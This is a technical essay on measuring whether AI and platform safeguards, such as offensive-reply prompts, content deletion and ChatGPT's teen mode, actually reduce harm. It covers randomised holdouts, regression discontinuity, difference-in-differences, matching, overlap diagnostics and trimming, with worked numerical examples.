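*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a holdout test at Twitter. When a user was about to send a reply that a classifier scored as offensive, a prompt asked whether they wanted to review it first. They could edit it, delete it or send it anyway. Twitter randomly assigned each user to the prompt or control group at their first such reply, and the test included 219,052 users over six weeks in early 2021. Users in the prompt group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4%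 fewer than the 6.20 in the control group. The total number of replies did not change significantly. Ordinary logs could not have supplied this comparison, because once Twitter prompts everyone who crosses the threshold, the only users without a prompt are those who wrote nothing that offensive.

Even this test leaves some questions open. Users cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt but fewer at each later one, so the effect after a year may be smaller than the six-week average. The prompts also affected people outside the test. When outsiders replied to tweets that had qualified for a prompt, 2.9% of their replies were offensive if the tweet came from the prompt group and 3.1% if from the control group. If users in the two groups reply to one another, the control group benefits too, and the test understates what prompting everyone would achieve. The classifier that triggered the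 prompts also counted the offensive replies, so users who disguised their swearing with asterisks may have been recorded as improving.

### Randomised tests of AI safeguards

No leading AI developer appears to have published a randomised test of a safeguard on its own traffic. The closest published study is *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Some practised maths with a tutor resembling ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version whose prompts were designed to protect learning, and some without AI. Grades during practice were 48% higher with the ordinary version than without AI, and 127% higher with the safeguarded one. After losing access, students who had used the ordinary version did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. The safeguards largely prevented this harm, which would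 not have shown up in logs from the practice sessions alone.

*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot as the safeguard itself. The researchers invited Reddit users whose toxic comments moderators had removed to talk with the chatbot about their behaviour online. About 12% agreed, or 893 people. The researchers randomised users only after they had agreed, so the control group was equally willing to take part. In the second of two waves, 34% of conversations showed some self-reflection. However, none of the five versions of the chatbot significantly changed the toxicity of participants' comments over the following four weeks, compared with the control group.

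Judged from the logs alone, the chatbot could easily have looked successful. People with a more hostile history were less likely to have a good conversation with it, so those who had one would probably have behaved better afterwards even if the chatbot did nothing. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. To detect a difference like the one on Twitter, a test needs about 30,000 users per group, assuming users vary as much as they did there.

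### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Regression discontinuity uses the hard thresholds that rule out matching. If a safeguard starts at a risk score of 0.80, exchanges that score 0.799 and 0.801 are nearly alike apart from the safeguard, so a sudden change in later harm at 0.80 is probably its effect. The method replaces the overlap assumption with the assumption that average harm would change smoothly with the score around the threshold, both if the safeguard were on for every exchange and if it were off for every exchange.

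The developer has to log the exact score and the threshold in force at the moment of decision. The analyst keeps the cases in a narrow band around the threshold, fits a line on each side with the most weight on the closest cases, and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold. A wider band includes more cases, but the estimate then depends more on the lines having the right shape. The analyst should also check that no other intervention starts at the same score, that the recorded covariates do not jump there, and that cases do not pile up on one side. A pile-up just below the threshold could mean that users have learned to stay under it.

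Sometimes crossing the threshold only makes the safeguard more likely. Adults whom ChatGPT's age prediction places in teen mode can leave it, for example, and some accounts below the threshold are in the mode because the user stated a teenage age. The design is then "fuzzy", and the analyst divides the jump in harm by the jump in the share of cases with the safeguard on. With $S$ for the score and $c$ for the threshold, the effect is

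$$\tau_c = \frac{\lim_{s\downarrow c}E[Y\mid S=s]-\lim_{s\uparrow c}E[Y\mid S=s]}{\lim_{s\downarrow c}E[D\mid S=s]-\lim_{s\uparrow c}E[D\mid S=s]}.$$

Suppose that at the threshold harm drops from 4.0 to 3.3 per 1,000 accounts, while the share in teen mode rises from 10% to 80%. The estimated effect is $-0.7/0.7=-1.0$ per 1,000, and it applies to accounts that are in the mode only because they crossed the threshold. The division is valid if crossing the threshold never takes an account out of the mode and affects harm only through the mode. The second condition fails if an adult sends a selfie to leave teen mode and then uses ChatGPT less out of annoyance.

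*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied a fuzzy design to Facebook comments. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement, and Facebook hid those that scored above a threshold. Above a second, higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the user. The design was fuzzy because user reports could also lead to a deletion and other systems could block one.

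The study drew on 412 million comments that US adults posted between June and August 2022, but used only each user's first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1. That left 162,149 people for estimating the one-week effect of deletion on users with no recent violations. In the table, an intervention means that Facebook hid or deleted a later comment by the same user.

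| Days after the comment | Change in interventions per user | Change in comments and posts per user | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.12 | −4.6 | 162,149 |
| 14 | −0.14 | −5.7 | 112,793 |
| 21 | −0.20 | −4.0 (not significant) | 84,592 |
| 28 | −0.19 | −2.0 (not significant) | 60,175 |

In the first week, deletion roughly halved later rule-breaking and reduced posting by about a third, compared with averages of 0.23 interventions and 13 comments for users just below the deletion threshold. By 28 days, the effect on posting had mostly faded but the effect on rule-breaking had not, although the longer periods cover fewer users. Deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people in threads that had 20 or fewer comments at the time. Hiding comments had no detectable effect.

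These results apply only to comments near a threshold. An unmistakable death threat would presumably score well above it, so the study can't show what deleting such threats achieves. Comments just below the deletion threshold had also passed the hiding threshold, so the study compares deletion with hiding rather than with doing nothing. For teen mode, a threshold study would estimate the effect on accounts whose age is hard to predict, though a developer probably cares more about accounts that clearly belong to 14-year-olds.

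### Staged rollouts and parallel trends

Difference-in-differences can cover all the accounts in a region rather than only those near a threshold. It needs a period when one region has the safeguard and another does not yet have it. OpenAI's plan to start age prediction in the EU some weeks after other places would create such a period. The analyst measures harm in both regions before and after the first region gets the safeguard, then subtracts the change in the later region from the change in the first. In this invented example, harm is the number of accounts per 1,000 with a confirmed dangerous reply in a given month.

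| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early region | 4.5 | 3.6 | −0.9 |
| Waiting region | 4.0 | 3.8 | −0.2 |

The estimated effect is $-0.9-(-0.2)=-0.7$ per 1,000. The regions may differ permanently in their level of harm, because subtraction removes any constant gap. What the method does assume is parallel trends, meaning that without the safeguard harm would have changed by the same amount in both:

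$$E[Y_{\text{after}}(0)-Y_{\text{before}}(0)\mid D=1]=E[Y_{\text{after}}(0)-Y_{\text{before}}(0)\mid D=0].$$

Comparing the change in harm between an early region and one still waiting for the safeguard fails if the regions differ in an unmeasured factor whose influence on harm changes over time. Suppose teenagers hold 20% of accounts in the early region and 10% in the waiting one. Between the two measurements, the school year starts and the extra harm from being a teenager rises from 5 to 8 per 1,000. Harm in the early region then rises by $0.1\times3=0.3$ per 1,000 more than in the waiting one, so if the comparison gives an effect of −0.7, the true effect is −1.0. Similar trends in both regions over several earlier months would be reassuring, but they could not rule out a change that starts with the school year.

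Anything else that affects one whole region, such as a news story or a new law, can look like an effect of the safeguard. Standard errors based on individual accounts ignore this uncertainty, and adding accounts doesn't remove it when there are only two regions. More regions with different start dates would help.

Park, Lipkovich and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift*, propose a way to relax the parallel trends assumption. They consider a randomised trial whose control group later switches to the treatment, and add outside records of people who never received it. A developer would be in a similar position if it ended a holdout after a month but wanted to know the safeguard's effect after a year, and had logs from a region without the safeguard.

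Their method needs trends to be parallel only among people who are alike in both the covariates and the hidden factor. The hidden factor isn't recorded, so the method uses two proxies for it. Once we account for the covariates and the hidden factor, the first proxy must be unrelated to the second and to whether a person is in the trial or the outside records, and the second must be unrelated to the trend in the outcome. For online tests, Park and colleagues suggest a person's earlier use of unrelated features as the first proxy and network delay as the second. In the outside records, the analyst looks for a function of the first proxy and the covariates that predicts the trend correctly on average at every value of the second proxy. Applying that function to the trial's control group gives the trend it would have followed without treatment.

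In data simulated to resemble an Alzheimer's trial, this method had a bias of −0.005, while three alternatives had biases between −0.54 and −0.90. Its standard error was large, at 0.48, and the first proxy in the simulation met the requirements by design. With real logs, a developer would have to argue that both proxies are suitable, because the data cannot confirm this.

### The objection to withholding a safeguard

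A holdout deliberately leaves some people without protection. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that exempting some users from moderation leaves up content that may harm others, and that malicious users could exploit the exemption. The objection is stronger for teen mode because the people at risk are minors.

A developer can estimate how much harm a holdout would allow before starting the test. In the earlier example, a safeguard halves harm from 1 to 0.5 per 1,000. With equal groups, the test needs about 47,000 accounts in the holdout, and about 24 people would come to harm that the safeguard would have prevented. If the holdout is only 5% of accounts, it needs about 32,000 accounts and about 16 people would come to such harm, but the test then needs about 610,000 accounts with the safeguard on. Sixteen more insults may be acceptable for learning whether a filter works, but sixteen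 more dangerous replies to suicidal teenagers are not if there is already good reason to think that the safeguard prevents them.

It is often uncertain whether a safeguard will reduce harm. Hotline referrals fell in Common Sense Media's tests after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, which suggests that a change meant to protect users could also remove some protection. Releasing such a change to everyone at once would expose all users to that risk and leave no comparison group for detecting any loss of protection.

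When a rollout has to be gradual, the developer can randomise its order. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, did this with teaching tools. They randomly assigned university classes to introduce AI tools their instructors had designed either at once or a term later, then compared changes from each class's past results. Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The interval is wide partly because the study randomised whole classes, and its 7,200 students were in only 55 classes. Random order makes parallel trends hold on average. But it avoids the ethical problem only if the delay is unavoidable, and the comparison ends once everyone has the safeguard.

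The developer can also randomise only where the classifier's prediction is uncertain. If an account has a predicted probability between 0.4 and 0.6 of belonging to a teenager, the developer doesn't know which version suits its owner. It can assign the version at random within that range and assign the clearer cases as usual. This gives an average effect across the range instead of at one threshold, and it doesn't rely on harm changing smoothly with the score. However, some teenagers in the range would go without the teen version, which OpenAI's policy of using that version when in doubt is meant to prevent. The result would also not carry over to accounts that clearly belong to teenagers.

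### Matching before difference-in-differences

When randomisation isn't possible, matching can make a staged rollout more convincing. The analyst matches each account in the region that gets the safeguard first with similar accounts in the region still waiting for it, uses each account's change in harm as the outcome, and applies the bias correction to those changes. The comparison then needs parallel trends only among accounts with the same covariates, and any difference between the regions that stays constant over time still cancels out.

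The choice of covariates needs care. Ham and Miratrix (2022), in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, show that matching on stable characteristics generally reduces bias, unless it removes one error that had been offsetting another. Matching on earlier values of the outcome can increase bias. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the groups in the hidden factor, and let $\beta_{\text{before}}$ and $\beta_{\text{after}}$ be its influence on harm in the two periods. If harm depends on the factor linearly and there are no other covariates, the biases are

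$$\text{without matching: } (\beta_{\text{after}}-\beta_{\text{before}})\,\delta, \qquad \text{matching on earlier harm: } \beta_{\text{after}}\,\delta\,(1-r).$$

Here $r$ is the reliability of earlier harm, the share of its variance that comes from the hidden factor rather than noise. Matching on earlier harm gives a bias no larger than before only if

$$r \ge 1-\left|1-\frac{\beta_{\text{before}}}{\beta_{\text{after}}}\right|.$$

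In the two-region example, $\delta$ is 0.1 and the influence rises from 5 to 8, so $r$ has to be at least 0.625. The actual value is far below 0.01, because dangerous replies are so rare that having one in a particular month barely helps predict whether the user is a teenager. Nearly every account had none in the earlier month. Matching on that record makes the two groups look equally safe beforehand and leaves no earlier gap to subtract. The bias rises from 0.3 to about 0.8 per 1,000, and the estimated effect shrinks from −0.7 to −0.2, while the true effect is −1.0.

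Several earlier periods together are more reliable than one. Ham and Miratrix re-examined a study that matched Missouri schools on their characteristics and past maths scores to estimate how a change of principal affects those scores. They concluded that matching on both had probably reduced the bias. But a school's average over several years is much less noisy than one account's record for a month. For rare harms, a developer would usually do better to match on stable features, such as how long the account has existed, and leave out last month's harm.

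## Whether the rule that switched the safeguard on leaves comparable traffic

Every method that adjusts logged data needs cases with the safeguard off that resemble those with it on. Whether a log contains such cases depends on the rule that turned the safeguard on, and the developer can look up that rule. Unconfoundedness fails if the rule used information about harm that the covariates leave out. Overlap fails if the covariates completely determine whether the safeguard is on.

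| What turned the safeguard on | Assumption in doubt | What the logs can offer |
|---|---|---|
| A percentage ramp | Neither, within each stage | A randomised comparison |
| A fixed score threshold | Overlap | An estimate near the threshold |
| A new model version | Overlap, or unconfoundedness if the analyst ignores dates | Little, unless the change affected some uses more than others |
| Region or plan | Overlap, or unconfoundedness if the analyst ignores region or plan | A comparison of trends, if start dates differ |
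| Staff reacting to an incident | Unconfoundedness | A repair only if the log records what staff reacted to |
| Users opting in or out | Unconfoundedness | No repair for unrecorded motives |

### Percentage ramps

Developers often turn a change on for 1% of accounts, then 10%, then everyone, using a random number attached to each account. At each stage, chance alone decides which accounts have the safeguard, so unconfoundedness and overlap both hold by design. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that random assignment guarantees overlap however many covariates the analyst uses. The covariates have to exclude the random number, because it has no bearing on harm and it perfectly predicts whether the safeguard is on, so matching on it would destroy overlap.

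The guarantee applies within a stage and can fail when an analyst pools several stages. In this invented ramp, the safeguard cuts harm by a quarter in each week, but harm is generally higher in the second week.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Both weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with the safeguard on | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Harm per 1,000, on | 3 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Cases with the safeguard off | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
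| Harm per 1,000, off | 4 | 8 | 4.4 |
| On minus off | −1 | −2 | +1.3 |

The pooled comparison has the wrong sign because most cases with the safeguard on come from the worse week. Exact matching on the week gives the correct average of −1.5.

Staff sometimes override a ramp, for example by exempting a large customer. The analyst can still compare accounts by their random numbers, as in a holdout, regardless of any overrides.

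### Fixed thresholds

If a safeguard comes on at a risk score of $c$, the propensity score is

$$e(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\ge c\\ 0 & \text{if } s<c.\end{cases}$$

Imbens and Lemieux (2008), in *Regression discontinuity designs*, note that unconfoundedness holds trivially here, because cases with the same score all have the same setting. But overlap fails at every score. Leaving the score out of the covariates would only hide the problem, since the analyst would then match risky cases to safer ones.

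If the safeguard switches on at a score of 0.80, an exchange that scores 0.90 is at least 0.10 away from every exchange with the safeguard off, however many exchanges the log holds. With matches this distant, the estimate depends on the outcome model, which can't be tested above the threshold because the log has no exchanges there with the safeguard off.

The five-account example has this problem. If harm without the safeguard levels off at 10 above a score of 0.5, the right answer is −0.5, but the bias correction extends a straight line and gives −3.5. A million copies of each account would still give −3.5, with a very narrow confidence interval.

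A weaker assumption, that harm without the safeguard never falls as the risk score rises, gives a more defensible answer. Under it, the two accounts with the safeguard on would have had at least 10 harmful replies per 1,000 messages without it. They actually had 9 and 10, so the safeguard reduced harm by at least 0.5 harmful replies per 1,000 messages on average. The developer can't say how much larger the reduction was, but the conclusion that the safeguard reduced harm no longer depends on the straight line.

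When a safeguard switches on at a fixed threshold, analysts usually estimate its effect only at that threshold, by regression discontinuity. If different groups face different thresholds, they can sometimes estimate the effect away from the threshold too. *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) does this by using untreated cases from the group with the higher threshold to stand in for the missing untreated cases in the other group. Suppose a filter starts at 0.6 in one region and 0.8 in another. Just below 0.6, where neither region has the filter, harm is 1 per 1,000 higher in the first region. At a score of 0.7, harm is 4 per 1,000 in the first region, with the filter on, and 6 per 1,000 in the second, with it off. If the gap between the regions without the filter is the same at 0.7 as just below 0.6, the first region would have had 7 per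 1,000 without the filter, so the filter's effect at that score is −3 per 1,000.

This assumes that the gap between regions is the same at every score, which resembles the parallel trends assumption. The analyst can check it only at scores where both regions have the filter off.

### New versions, regions and plans

More data can fill gaps that arise in a log by chance, but not gaps created by a rule. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke. Guidelines rule out clot-dissolving drugs for them, so even a much larger registry would contain no comparable treated patients.

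When a safeguard comes with a new model version, it is on for every case after the launch and none before, so cases with and without it never come from the same period. If the analyst matches September's accounts to August's and ignores the date, any change caused by the start of the school year will be attributed to the safeguard. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) lists other changes that tend to coincide with a launch, including marketing campaigns and press coverage.

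Tribbia, who works at Google, proposes a way round this for chatbot usage logs. New versions rarely improve every skill equally, so people using the same version experience different improvements depending on their tasks. A user's exposure to quality is

$$Q_{it}=\sum_c w_{ic}\,q_{c,v(t)},$$

where $w_{ic}$ is the share of user $i$'s activity in task category $c$ during the first seven weeks, and $q_{c,v(t)}$ is the rated quality of the version in use at time $t$ on that category. The estimator subtracts the average exposure among all users of a version and controls for the version itself. Anything that affects all of its users equally, such as a press story, then drops out. Fixing the shares in advance keeps users who move towards the improved tasks from distorting the result.

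Tribbia tested the estimator only on synthetic data, with 100,000 simulated users, three versions and 26 weeks. The estimator recovered 81% to 88% of a known effect on the number of days users were active, compared with 63% for a regression that ignored versions. It fell short because people's usual tasks were measured with error. Dividing the estimate by the measured reliability of the shares, 0.861, brought it to 102% of the true effect. The same correction worsened the estimate for session length, moving it from 99% to 115%.

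Tribbia concedes that unobserved user traits could affect both the tasks people choose and how their engagement changes over time. Software engineers and creative writers, for instance, might have had different engagement trends anyway. The simulations do not include such a hidden trait, so the recovery rates do not show how much bias it would cause.

A developer could adapt the method to a version that adds protections on self-harm but not fraud, by comparing users of that version who had discussed self-harm more often beforehand with those who had discussed it less. This would remove the effects of the launch publicity. But people who often discuss self-harm may be in a crisis that is worsening or easing, which would change their harm over time. The estimator therefore depends on unconfoundedness, as matching does. It also provides no comparison if the safeguard applies equally to every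 topic.

Rules based on region or plan leave similar gaps. OpenAI introduced age prediction on consumer plans, so business accounts had no chance of getting it. Matching consumer accounts to business accounts assumes that the plan is unrelated to harm once the recorded covariates are accounted for. That is hard to believe, because an employer may monitor the business account while nobody monitors the consumer account.

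As a partial check, the analyst can use the logs to match accounts across regions or plans in the months before anyone had the safeguard and see whether harm was equal. If harm differed by a stable amount, difference-in-differences is the better method.

### Staff reacting to incidents

Staff sometimes turn a safeguard on because something has gone wrong. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and remove the filters after a period with few or no violations.

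If the filter came on automatically after a set number of violations, such as three, that would be another fixed threshold. If staff have discretion, some users with three violations will have the filter and others will not, so the analyst can match them. Whether those matches are fair depends on why staff chose as they did. They would probably be fair if a backlog had delayed some reviews, but they would not be if a reviewer had applied the filter after reading an alarming message.

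An invented example shows how far off a matching estimate can be when the data omit the reason staff turned a safeguard on. All cases have the same recorded covariates, and the safeguard halves harm for everyone. Staff turned it on mostly for traffic with a recent incident report, but those reports are in a separate system and missing from the matching data.

| | Recent incident report | No report | Average |
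|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per 1,000 without the safeguard | 20 | 5 | |
| Harm per 1,000 with the safeguard | 10 | 2.5 | |
| Share of on-cases | 80% | 20% | |
| Share of off-cases | 20% | 80% | |
| Logged harm per 1,000, on-cases | 10 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Logged harm per 1,000, off-cases | 20 | 5 | 8 |

The comparison shows a rise of 0.5 per 1,000. Without the safeguard, the on-cases would have had $0.8\times20+0.2\times5=17$ harmful outcomes per 1,000, so the safeguard's true effect on them was $8.5-17=-8.5$ per 1,000. The error is 9 per 1,000, which is the difference between the on-cases' and off-cases' harm rates without the safeguard.

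No outcome model can remove this error. Let $m(x)$ be any outcome model at all and $M$ any number of matches. Because a case and its matches have equal covariates, $m(X_i)-m(X_j)=0$, and the average filled-in outcome is

$$E\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\in J_M(i)}\big(Y_j+m(X_i)-m(X_j)\big)\right]=E[Y\mid D=0,X=x]=8.$$

The right value is 17. Using more matches only makes the estimate of 8 more precise. With a million cases in each group, the 95% interval for the effect would run from about +0.25 to +0.75, and the developer would conclude that the safeguard had increased harm when it had halved it. Double robustness doesn't help either, as with the log of 20,000 accounts that lacked hours of use.

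Adding the reports to the matching data fully solves the problem. Cases with a report then give an effect of −10 and the rest −2.5, which average −8.5 when weighted 80 to 20. A partial record is much less useful. If the log contained a random half of the reports, the estimate would be −3.5. Matching would be right for the on-cases with a recorded report, but the other on-cases would still include many more cases whose reports are missing from the log than their matches would.

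Under a rule like Anthropic's, an account's later violations partly reflect what the filter blocked, and accounts that have recently lost the filter are back in the off-group. The analyst should therefore use each filtered account's history as it stood when staff first applied the filter, and match the account to others with a similar history on that date.

### Users opting in or out

Users who turn on a stricter filter may already be careful, which would make the filter look better than it is, or they may have turned it on after a frightening conversation, which would make it look worse. The log seldom records why they turned it on. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes the same problem when users choose between language models. A user who likes concise summaries may pick a model known for them and then rate its summaries more highly than other users would.

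Their solution combines a small randomised sample with replay. The developer reruns each model on stored prompts to see what it would have produced. The randomised sample shows how people respond to a given output when they did not choose the model themselves. If $x$ is the prompt and its context, the average outcome under model $a$ is

$$q(x,a)=E_{\text{output}\sim a}\big[r(x,\text{output})\big],$$

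where $r(x,\text{output})$ is the average outcome for that prompt and output in the randomised sample. The ordinary log plays no part in this formula. It can make the estimate of $r$ more precise, but the causal comparison is valid without it.

Jin and Syrgkanis tested this with 20 models summarising 48 news articles. They measured how far the recommended model's score fell short of the best available score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using 2,000 logged cases alongside only 20 randomised labels reduced the average shortfall from 0.0170 to 0.0128. With 200 randomised labels, the average shortfall without the log was 0.0121, slightly smaller than with the best method that used the log. They used real summaries but simulated the users' choices, so the results don't show how strong this bias is in practice.

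For a filter on single replies, a developer could replay stored prompts with the filter on and off. This assumes that a user's hidden circumstances do not affect the output given the prompt and the model, and that the filter affects harm only through that output. Both assumptions are reasonable for one reply but fail over a month in teen mode, because each reply changes what the teenager writes next. Jin and Syrgkanis restrict their result to single exchanges for this reason.

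### Why more covariates make overlap harder

Adding covariates is the natural response to the incident example, but it gradually uses up the overlap. Suppose half the accounts have the safeguard on, and a log has 100 independent yes/no features. Each is present in 60% of on-accounts and 40% of off-accounts. Any one of them is only weakly informative, since its presence multiplies the odds of being on by 1.5 and its absence divides them by 1.5. But a typical on-account has 60 of the features and lacks 40, so its odds of being on are

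$$1.5^{60-40}\approx 3{,}300\ \text{to}\ 1.$$

Its propensity is 0.9997, and almost no off-account resembles it. With 20 such features, the typical propensity would be a manageable 0.84.

D'Amour and colleagues prove a general version for logs in which every propensity lies between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. With two groups of equal size and $p$ covariates that are independent within each group, each with a standard deviation of 1, the average absolute difference between the groups' covariate means can be at most

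$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4\right)}.$$

The table gives this limit in standard deviations.

| Independent covariates ($p$) | Propensities from 0.1 to 0.9 | Propensities from 0.01 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

With a thousand independent covariates, the groups can overlap well only if they are almost the same on average. They can differ much more and still overlap well when the covariates are strongly correlated, as many in a log are. For example, twenty measures of how much someone uses ChatGPT may limit overlap little more than one measure does.

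The same work suggests a cheap test. The analyst trains a classifier to predict from the covariates whether the safeguard was on, and measures its accuracy on cases it has not seen. The share of traffic with propensities between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ can be no larger than

$$\frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{\eta}.$$

If the classifier is right 99% of the time, at most 10% of the traffic has a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. Lower accuracy does not prove that overlap is good, because a more accurate classifier might exist.

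One remedy is to drop covariates that predict whether the safeguard was on but have no other connection with harm, such as the random number used to assign traffic in a gradual rollout. D'Amour and colleagues favour developing methods that remove such information while preserving unconfoundedness. A risk score can't be dropped on these grounds, because it also predicts harm.

### Trimming and the change of question

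Analysts more often deal with poor overlap by trimming, which means dropping cases whose propensity is close to 0 or 1. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, worked out which cases to drop to get the most precise estimate. Keeping only cases with estimated propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 approximates this rule well for a wide range of distributions.

Dropping data can improve precision because a case's contribution to the variance is proportional to $1/[e(1-e)]$, where $e$ is its propensity. This quantity is 4 at a propensity of 0.5 and 101 at 0.01. If half the log is at each value and the noise is the same everywhere, dropping the cases at 0.01 cuts the variance of the estimate by about 85%, even though it halves the sample.

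Few cases may remain. In the job-training data that Abadie and Imbens also used, the optimal rule dropped 2,363 of 2,675 people, leaving 312. The variance was 160,000 times smaller than when estimating the average effect for everyone, which shows that estimating that effect was practically impossible. It was 60% smaller than when estimating the effect on the trainees, which is the aim of most studies of these data.

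Trimming also changes which accounts the estimate covers. Suppose that 70% of teen-mode accounts clearly belong to teenagers, with a propensity of 0.98, and the mode lowers harm among them by 2 per 1,000. The other 30% are of uncertain age, with a propensity of 0.6, and the mode lowers harm among them by 0.5 per 1,000. The effect on the on-group is $0.7\times(-2)+0.3\times(-0.5)=-1.55$ per 1,000, but trimming removes the accounts with a propensity of 0.98, so the trimmed estimate is −0.5. This is a good estimate of the effect on accounts of uncertain age, but it leaves out the teenagers for whom OpenAI built the mode.

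Crump and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but argue that a precise estimate for part of the population can be more useful than an imprecise one for all of it, particularly when the aim is to find out whether a treatment harms anyone. That reasoning suits a developer checking a new safeguard for side effects. But *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap via Polynomial Approximation* (2026) argues that the average effect over the whole population can remain the right target, and that limited overlap alone is no reason to replace it. The alternative to restricting the population is to extrapolate under stated assumptions.

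I think trimming is acceptable when evaluating a safeguard if the report says which accounts remain and what share of the on-group they make up. Describing the trimmed result as the effect on everyone introduces a bias. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) illustrates this with a trimmed AIPW estimator, whose estimates move further from the full effect as the region without overlap grows.

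### Checking the matches

The distance from each case to its matches is the most direct evidence on overlap. Analysts can repeat the matching on a random half of the log and compare distances. With four continuous covariates and good overlap, halving the log should increase the typical distance by about 19%, because distances shrink in proportion to $N^{-1/4}$. If the distances for high-risk on-cases barely change, those cases probably lie in a region with no off-cases, and a larger log won't add any.

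Another check is whether a case lies within the range of the other group. With one covariate, the range runs from the group's lowest value to its highest. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) extends the check to several covariates by testing whether the case lies in the other group's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all its points. The outcome model interpolates for cases inside the hull but has to extrapolate for those outside it. Few datasets pass this test with many covariates, so it is most useful for the three or four that matter most.

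Reuse counts show how many off-cases the estimate really depends on. If off-case $j$ serves as a match $K_j$ times, the effective number of off-cases is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j K_j\big)^2}{\sum_j K_j^2}.$$

Suppose 1,000 on-cases are each matched to one off-case. Half have a match of their own, and the other half share five off-cases, each used 100 times. The analyst has used 505 off-cases, but the effective number is about 20. One unusual account among the five could change the result.

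The remaining check is balance, which means that the measured covariates have similar distributions in the two matched groups. According to Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, estimates from matching on the propensity score are valid only if this holds. The usual measure is the standardised difference, the difference in means divided by the covariate's standard deviation. *Does capitation affect patient satisfaction and prevalence of out-of-pocket payments*, a study of health insurance in Ghana, uses the common cut-offs of a standardised difference below 0.1 and a ratio of the two variances between 0.8 and 1.25.

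For rare harm, an imbalance limit of 0.1 standard deviations can be too lenient. If harm rises by 2 per 1,000 for each standard deviation of a risk score, an imbalance of 0.1 adds an error of 0.2 per 1,000 before any bias correction. That is 40% of the effect of a safeguard that lowers harm from 1 to 0.5 per 1,000. Setting a stricter limit for covariates that strongly predict harm makes more sense than using one limit for all.

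Significance tests are a poor way to judge balance. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* examined 894 articles in leading medical journals. About a fifth reported no diagnostic, and the most common choice among the rest was a hypothesis test. Such tests depend on sample size, so discarding cases can make balance appear to improve. In a log with a million cases per group, a trivial difference of 0.01 standard deviations is highly significant. *Testing limited overlap* offers a formal test of whether overlap, rather than balance, is good enough for the usual estimators, before or after trimming.

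The incident example would pass all of these checks. The match distances are zero, the covariates balance exactly and no off-case needs heavy reuse, yet the estimate is wrong by 9 per 1,000. To find that error, the analyst would have to ask the staff who turned on the safeguard what they had seen, and check whether the log contains it.

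## Whether model outputs can serve as matching covariates

If the log lacks something that affected both the safeguard and the harm, a developer can use a model to infer it. A classifier can score how risky a conversation looks, an age model can estimate whether the user is a teenager, and a language model can turn a message into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its content. These model-output covariates are easy to compute for every case. Whether matching on such a covariate removes bias depends mostly on how it relates to the safeguard, and an accurate score can be a worse covariate than an inaccurate one.

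### Scores that the switch-on rule used

Suppose a classifier flags some conversations as high-risk, and a developer turns a filter on for a random 80% of the flagged conversations and a random 20% of the others. Matching on the flag is then enough, however badly it measures risk. With $S$ for the flag,

$$\big(Y(0),Y(1)\big) \perp D \mid S,$$

because among conversations with the same flag, only the random draw decides which ones get the filter. Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, give the general result for text. If adjusting for the whole text would remove the bias, so does adjusting for any summary of it that preserves the propensity score.

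In an invented example, half of all conversations are truly high-risk. Harm occurs in 20 per 1,000 of these and 4 per 1,000 of the rest. The filter has no effect, and the flag is right 80% of the time. The harm rate is 14.9 per 1,000 with the filter on and 9.1 with it off, a raw gap of 5.8. But 80% of flagged conversations are truly high-risk whether the filter is on or off, so their harm rate is 16.8 in both groups. Among unflagged conversations it is 7.2 in both. Matching on the flag therefore correctly gives an effect of zero.

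Matching on a more accurate flag would give the wrong answer here. Suppose the developer has replaced the classifier and kept only the new one's flags, which are right 90% of the time and make errors unrelated to the old one's. Matching on the new flag leaves a gap of 2.3 per 1,000 because, among conversations with the same new flag, those that the old classifier flagged are more likely to be high-risk and more likely to have the filter. The developer therefore has to log the score that the rule used at the time, since even a more accurate later score can't replace it.

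This argument also needs overlap, which a fixed threshold rules out. Some systems vary the treatment by accident. For example, a cascade might skip its second classifier when servers are busy, so two exchanges with the same score get different treatment. If servers are busiest late at night, when harm is also more common, the analyst has to match on the hour as well.

The score must also be the only factor related to harm in the rule for applying the safeguard. ChatGPT's predicted age does not meet this condition for teen mode, because adults can leave the mode by verifying their age.

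### Scores that stand in for an unrecorded cause

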